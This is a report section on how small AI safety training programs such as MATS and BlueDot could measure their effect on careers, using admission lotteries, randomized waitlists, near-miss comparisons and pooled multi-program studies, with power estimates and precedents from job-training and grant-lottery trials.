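A small program that turns away good applicants can learn the most by drawing lots for its last few places. If staff or mentors won't accept that, it can put its waitlist in random order, draw lots for places in an online course, or compare past applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. Most of these designs take several cohorts, and some don't fit the way AI safety programs choose people.

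### A lottery for the last places

Staff sort applicants into clear admits, borderline applicants and clear rejections. Clear admits get places, and a lottery among the borderline applicants fills the rest. For example, a fellowship with 60 places might admit 40 people outright and draw the other 20 from 60 borderline applicants it would be happy to take. The 40 who lose the lottery are the control group for the 20 who win.

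One such round could reliably detect only an effect of about 38 percentage points or more. Six rounds together could detect one of about 16 points or more. The result would apply only to borderline applicants, not to the 40 clear admits.

This design suits an in-person fellowship whose staff can't confidently rank the applicants near the admissions cutoff. MATS seems to be in that position. After comparing applications with mentors' later ratings, it concluded that fine ranking within the top fifth of applicants is "largely guesswork", because how well a fellow does depends so much on things outside the application, such as the project and the mentor.

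Staff also need a rule for who counts as borderline. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses reviewers' scores to estimate a range for each proposal's true rank, and proposals whose range straddles the funding line can go into a draw. In a 2025 paper, Alexander Goldberg, Giulia Fanti and Nihar Shah argue that most existing rules for such draws are ad hoc. They propose setting each candidate's odds to maximize the number of truly top candidates selected if the true ranks turn out to be the least favorable ones the ranges allow.

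The lottery fails if staff keep moving people out of the draw. If they admit 55 applicants outright and fill the last five places by lottery from 15 people, they will need 24 rounds to reach 120 winners, compared with six for the wider draw. They should therefore set the number of drawn places before they read any applications.

ML4Good sometimes has places left after admitting everyone who meets a fixed standard, so it rejects no qualified applicants who could serve as a comparison group. It could use a lottery to admit some applicants just below the standard, which would test whether the standard is too high.

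### Places on an online course

An online course can admit students by lottery from the applicants who meet its standard, and it may have enough applicants to detect a modest effect. BlueDot turns away more than half the applicants to its introductory course, and some of them presumably would have done well.

A program that doesn't want to turn applicants away can randomize their start dates instead, offering half of them a place now and half a place in three months. This works for outcomes that change quickly, such as scores on a knowledge test or the number of job applications sent. It can't measure the course's effect on careers after 18 months, because by then both groups have taken it. BlueDot could also randomly assign people to the six-day or six-week version of its technical course. This would show which format works better, but not whether either is better than no course.

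The closest precedent is the pair of trials in Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions*. The organization invited 161 of 321 applicants to its online course and emailed the rest to say it couldn't offer them a place. Fewer people in the control group completed the surveys, so the organization also looked up applicants' jobs on LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after they applied. This avoids the problem of missing answers, but few people change careers that quickly.

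The course's low completion rate also made its trial less likely to detect an effect, and the control group could easily have found similar material online.

### Lenient and strict reviewers

Some programs have already randomized admission without noticing, by handing applications to reviewers in no particular order. Suppose each of two reviewers reads 300 applications. One admits 20% and the other 10%. Apart from luck, the two piles contain equally good applicants, so any difference in later careers comes from the extra admissions. The evaluator divides the difference in outcomes by the difference in admission rates:

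$$\text{effect} = \frac{\bar Y_{\text{lenient}} - \bar Y_{\text{strict}}}{0.20 - 0.10}.$$

The design costs almost nothing but has very little statistical power. If the fellowship raises entry into the field by 20 percentage points, the two groups will differ by only 2 points, because their attendance rates differ by only 10 points. The required sample size is proportional to the inverse square of that attendance gap, so this study needs 1 / 0.1² = 100 times as many people as a lottery in which every winner attends and no loser does.

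It also assumes that the strict reviewer would reject everyone the lenient one rejects. If one reviewer favors mathematicians and the other programmers, the estimate mixes gains for some people with losses for others and can be far from the effect on either group.

MATS could not use this design for its 2026 round because a language model scored the applications centrally, so no applicant was assigned a lenient reviewer by chance. At the last stage, applicants chose which mentors to apply to, and people who apply to a famous mentor probably differ from those who don't.

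### Would a look back at near misses work for MATS?

Laura Thomas-Walters, whose audit of 17 programs this report described earlier, proposes a design that doesn't require a lottery. A program would use its old application scores to find applicants just above and just below the cutoff, then look up who was working full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. This design suits a program that admits people strictly in order of score and has kept its records. She suggests that small programs pool their data.

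A near-miss study would probably not work for MATS. The program has applicant scores, a cutoff and thousands of past applicants, but the study also requires that passing the cutoff greatly improve someone's chance of a place. Going by MATS's own figures, it does not appear to.

Many applicants with low scores still reached the mentors. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* divides applicants to the largest track into fifths by score. The share who reached the mentors was 16% in the lowest fifth, 30%, 31% and 58% in the next three, and nearly 100% in the top fifth. This is partly because there were three other ways to reach the mentors, which MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes. Fourteen people advanced because of a high score on a coding test and 133 because a language model had recommended them to particular mentors. Others were trainees of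 Neel Nanda, a mentor who runs a separate selection process.

Most low scorers also gained little from reaching the mentors, though it is hard to tell how little. MATS reports that mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had passed the gate in the regular way. Those 14 averaged 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 4, while people stopped at the gate averaged 1.78, so the 14 can't have narrowly cleared a cutoff.

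A second analysis, MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?*, concludes that low scorers "essentially never get ranked", but its own figures contradict this. It covers 575 people, all of whom had reached the mentors. Mentors ranked 19% of the lowest-scoring tenth and 7%, 30% and 2% of the next three tenths, or about 14% of the four groups together. The analysis recommends a strict minimum score at around the 30th to 40th percentile. Even a minimum at the 30th percentile would have excluded about 32 of the 130 people in these data whom mentors ranked.

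About two-thirds of ranked applicants got offers, so since 14% were ranked, roughly 9% got an offer. If passing the gate raises the chance of an offer by 9 percentage points, a near-miss study needs more than 100 times as many people as it would if the gate alone decided admission. The true figure could be higher or lower, because some of these low scorers had bypassed the gate.

The final choices don't follow the score either. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the score with the order in which 25 mentors or teams ranked their applicants. The correlations ranged from −0.60 to +0.88 and averaged about 0.15. The score is therefore a poor guide to whom a mentor ranks first, so MATS can't use it to identify near misses at the last stage. The variation doesn't show that mentors disagree about what makes a good fellow, because each list had only 5 to 24 people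 and luck alone could produce that much variation.

### What MATS could compare instead

Mentors' own lists are more useful. MATS reports that 126 people received offers, 63 were on the waitlist, and another 330 had received a work test, an interview or some other sign of interest from at least one mentor. The 63 and the 330 all came closer to getting a place than the average rejected applicant. If MATS compared the 126 people with offers to the 63 on the waitlist, it could detect an effect of about 22 points, but the estimate would include selection bias because mentors generally made offers to the people they liked best.

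MATS could reduce that bias by using differences in how many fellows each mentor can take. For its winter 2024–25 program, MATS set these numbers before the mentors chose anyone, based largely on outside advisors' recommendations and ratings of the mentors. Suppose two mentors each rank their applicants, and one has three places while the other has five. The applicants ranked fourth and fifth get in with the second mentor but not with the first, so an evaluator can compare the two groups.

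Mentors with more places may attract stronger applicants. The study can check for this by comparing the applicants ranked sixth to eighth on each list, since neither mentor admits them. If the two groups do equally well, the comparison of applicants ranked fourth and fifth is more believable. With lists this short, the study would need several years of data, and MATS would have to keep the full rankings and the number of places.

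### A waitlist in random order

In future rounds, a program can run a small lottery on its waitlist and hardly change how it selects people. Mentors mark everyone they would accept as a replacement, a computer puts those people in random order, and staff offer them places in that order as places open up. The people who never get an offer form the control group. This suits a program whose mentors insist on choosing their first picks but don't mind much who replaces a dropout.

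But few places open up. Eight of the people ARENA selected for summer 2026 could not attend. If a program filled eight places from a waitlist of 40, the smallest effect it could detect would be 55 points. After ten such rounds, it would still be about 17 or 18 points.

Comparing people who got offers with those who didn't can also be biased. Offers stop when someone accepts the last place, so the last person to get an offer always accepts. If a list has one place and half of the people on it would accept an offer, then on average across many such lists, 69% of those who get an offer would accept, compared with 50% of the whole list. People who would accept are probably more interested in the field, so those with offers would do better than the rest even if the program had no effect. Clément de Chaisemartin and Luc Behaghel described this bias in 2020 and worked out weights that correct it.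 The bias is small when a list fills many places but serious when each mentor has a separate list with one opening.

### One study across several programs

Programs that are too small to run a study alone can each run their own admissions lottery, use the same outcome measure and share the results. Kairos is building Talent Commons, a database of program participants and job applicants who agree to share their information, and the records could be kept there.

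People often apply to several programs, and someone who loses one draw may win another a month later. The programs therefore need a shared identifier for each applicant to track which losers joined another program. A pooled study can also be biased if programs withdraw after seeing poor results of their own. They can prevent this by giving an outside analyst their lists of winners and losers on the day of the draw.

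If two similar fellowships would both accept the same 40 people, they could also use a random draw to send half to each. Every accepted applicant would get a place, but the study would measure only the difference between the two programs. If it found no difference, both might have the same effect or neither might have any. People with a strong preference for one fellowship would also have to be left out of the draw.

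### What made other programs refuse

Most of the job-training centers that researchers approached for the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) trial refused to join. Fred Doolittle and Linda Traeger recorded the centers' concerns in 1990. About 62% worried about the ethics and public relations of assigning people at random, and 54% about denying services to the control group. Almost half feared that a control group would make it harder to recruit enough trainees.

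A later trial, of the programs that replaced JTPA, had much more success recruiting sites. Researchers picked 30 local areas at random, and 26 agreed to take part, although persuading the areas took 18 months. Mathematica Policy Research (2015) considers small control groups critical to this success. About 6% of people went into each of the two groups with restricted services, and they could still use basic help such as job listings. Local staff didn't want to damage their relationships with employers, so people whom employers had picked for training were exempt from random assignment. A fellowship could exempt mentors' first picks for the same reason.

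More than 97% of the people asked to join that trial consented. That rate may overstate how many approved of the trial, because anyone who refused could get only the basic services while the study was enrolling people.

Political opposition can end a trial, as it did with Upward Bound, a federal program that helps disadvantaged high school students prepare for college. A first trial in the 1990s found little effect on college enrollment overall, but critics objected that one unusual project had counted for about a quarter of the national estimate. In 2006 the Department of Education began a second trial and required projects to recruit more students than they had places for, so that they could turn some away at random. Project staff objected to raising poor teenagers' hopes and then disappointing some of them. In 2008 the department canceled the trial, and Congress barred it from requiring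 such programs to recruit students for a control group.

A selective fellowship already turns away most of its applicants, so it doesn't need to recruit anyone just to reject them. This makes the ethical objection much weaker than it was for Upward Bound.

### Funders that draw lots

Some research funders that don't plan to evaluate their grants still award them by lottery, because reviewers can't reliably separate proposals of similar quality. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unusual ideas. Reviewers remove proposals that don't meet the standard, and the council draws lots among the rest.

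In 2020 Mengyao Liu and colleagues published a survey of people who had applied for these grants. Of the 126 who answered, 63% found the lottery acceptable and 25% didn't. Fewer supported using lotteries for other kinds of grant, with 40% in favor and 37% against. Only 39% of the people contacted replied, and those who had won money were more favorable, so applicants as a whole may like lotteries less than these figures suggest. Several respondents said they would support a draw if the funder had already removed the weak proposals and funded the outstanding ones, which is the case when a lottery fills only the last places.

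The British Academy began drawing lots for its small research grants in 2022 and later reported that more of the awards went to researchers from ethnic minorities. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the draw from a change in who applied. Announcing a lottery might also change who applies to a fellowship. Some very strong candidates might not apply, and some who would otherwise have expected rejection might. The study would then describe people who apply to a fellowship with a lottery, who may differ slightly from earlier applicants.

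### The case against a lottery at MATS

Ryan Kidd of MATS has set out the main objections. Mentors are volunteers, so MATS can't force them to accept anyone, and the best mentors want to work only with the best fellows. Accepting even slightly weaker fellows wastes scarce mentoring. The most important results, such as new organizations, appear 6 to 18 months after the program, and Kidd expects artificial general intelligence within a few years.

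The first objection rules out a lottery among all applicants, but not one among applicants a mentor has already approved. A mentor with five places could fill three with first picks and the other two by lottery from five acceptable applicants. MATS could also limit the lottery to mentors who agree to it. For the winter 2024–25 program, 87 people applied to be mentors and together asked for 223 fellows, when MATS expected to accept only 80. So it could probably replace a few mentors who left over a lottery, unless they were the ones applicants most wanted to work with.

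In the 60-place example, choosing 20 of the 60 borderline applicants by lottery instead of by score would lower the whole cohort's average performance by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. The 20 with the best scores would average about 1.09 standard deviations above the borderline group's mean score, and their later performance would be better by 1.09 times the correlation between score and performance. Application data explained 8% of the variance in mentors' ratings in one MATS cohort and 34% in another, which implies correlations of about 0.3 and 0.6. Choosing by score would therefore improve the performance of those 20 fellows by roughly 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, or a third of that averaged over all 60 places. The loss from a lottery could be larger if interviews and work tests reveal more than the application does.

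The strength of Kidd's point about time depends on what a result could change. A lottery held now can't improve the current cohort, but in two years its result could influence how many places the program offers or whether a funder pays for a second site. Suppose a cohort is worth 100 units, the draw reduces that by 3, and the result has a 10% chance of leading to a change that adds 20 units to each of four later cohorts. If those decisions still matter when the result arrives, the expected gain is 0.1 × 20 × 4 = 8 units, so the draw is worth holding if the chance that they will is at least 3 / 8 ≈ 38%. These figures are invented, and people who disagree about AI timelines will choose different ones. Someone who expects the field to change completely within two years has a good reason to skip the study.

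Results sometimes change decisions, as when Congress cut the budget for youth training after the JTPA trial. To test whether it would act on the results, a fellowship can write down before the lottery what it would do if the effect on borderline applicants were near zero, and what if it were 20 points. If it would run the same program either way, it should not hold the lottery.

Kidd suggests that a panel of experts could rate fellows' research at the end of the program. This would be much faster, but the panel would also need similar work from a control group.

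### Is it fair to applicants?

Qualified applicants may feel cheated if they are rejected by chance, and Job Corps gave its applicants more reason than most to feel that way. Mother Jones' *Job Corps Lottery* (1999), by a reporter who had worked as an admissions counselor for the program, describes how the trial turned away one in 12 eligible applicants to form a control group. They could not enroll for three years, with no exemptions or appeals. People who would not sign a waiver agreeing to the study were told to reapply after enrollment in it had ended. Researchers paid control group members $10 for each follow-up interview.

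A fellowship can avoid most of this by letting lottery losers apply again in the next round, as many rejected applicants already do. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of applicants in summer 2026 had applied before, and mentors ranked 15% of them, compared with 6% of first-time applicants. Some losers will get in later and shrink the difference between the groups, but the evaluator can correct for this by using the first draw, as in the studies of Dutch medical schools.

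Selecting applicants by rank instead of by draw is also partly arbitrary. If staff can't tell the 55th applicant from the 65th, the 65th has no good reason to lose a place under either method, but a draw at least makes that plain. This argument doesn't apply to outstanding applicants, who have a real claim to a place, which is another reason to admit the clear cases first.

A program could also give losers a letter stating that they met its standard. That would soften the disappointment and might help them find work. But both groups would then have the fellowship's endorsement, so the study would mostly measure the effects of the training, contacts and stipend, not the endorsement.

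### A protocol for one fellowship

The fellowship runs two cohorts a year, with 60 places in each. In each cohort, it gives 40 places to clear admits and fills the other 20 by lottery. It could run the study as follows.

The program states on its application form that a draw, which applies to all applicants, may decide some of the places. Applicants can use a separate checkbox to let the program look up their public career records for research for five years, and refusing does not affect admission. People who applied before the checkbox was added have not agreed to this, so the program needs either their consent or a documented legal basis to study earlier rounds.

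Before the first draw, the evaluator posts a plan on a public registry such as the Open Science Framework, where Animal Advocacy Careers registered both of its trials. The plan names one main outcome, such as being in paid AI safety work for at least half of a normal week, 18 months after the admission decision. It lists which employers and kinds of work count, and how to classify doctoral students and people still on a program stipend. It also states the number of cohorts, the method of analysis and how the program will respond to different results. Publishing the plan makes it much harder to switch later to whichever outcome looks best.

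Mentors then mark their first picks and everyone else they would accept. Someone outside the selection team runs the draw within each mentor's list, using a random number that nobody could know in advance, such as the next result of a public lottery. Applicants on more than one list will have better odds, so a computer can repeat the procedure 10,000 times with different random numbers to estimate each person's chance of an offer, which the evaluator needs for the analysis. Staff save the lists, the odds and the result, and may not swap anyone afterwards.

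Applicants who lose the draw get an email the same day. It explains that they met the standard but were not drawn, invites them to apply again, and suggests other programs with open places.

At 18 months, a research assistant spends the same amount of time searching for each person in the draw. The assistant copies each person's current job into a spreadsheet, leaving out their name, the fellowship and anything else that would reveal who won. Two people independently decide whether each job counts, and a third settles any disagreement. The evaluator reports how often the first two agreed and how many people in each group the assistant couldn't find.

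After six cohorts, there are 120 winners and 240 losers. Suppose everyone had the same odds, and 78 winners (65%) and 120 losers (50%) work in the field. The estimated effect of an offer is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 26. If 90% of the winners attended and 15% of the losers got in later, the offer raised attendance by 75 points, so the estimated effect of attending is 15 / 0.75 = 20 points, with an interval from about 6 to 34. If the odds were unequal, the evaluator would compare only people who had the same chance of an offer. Asking hiring managers who else they would have hired would help show how many of the additional people in the field displaced someone else.

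The last of these results would arrive four years after the first draw. Three similar fellowships following the same plan could reach the same sample size with two cohorts each and finish in two years.
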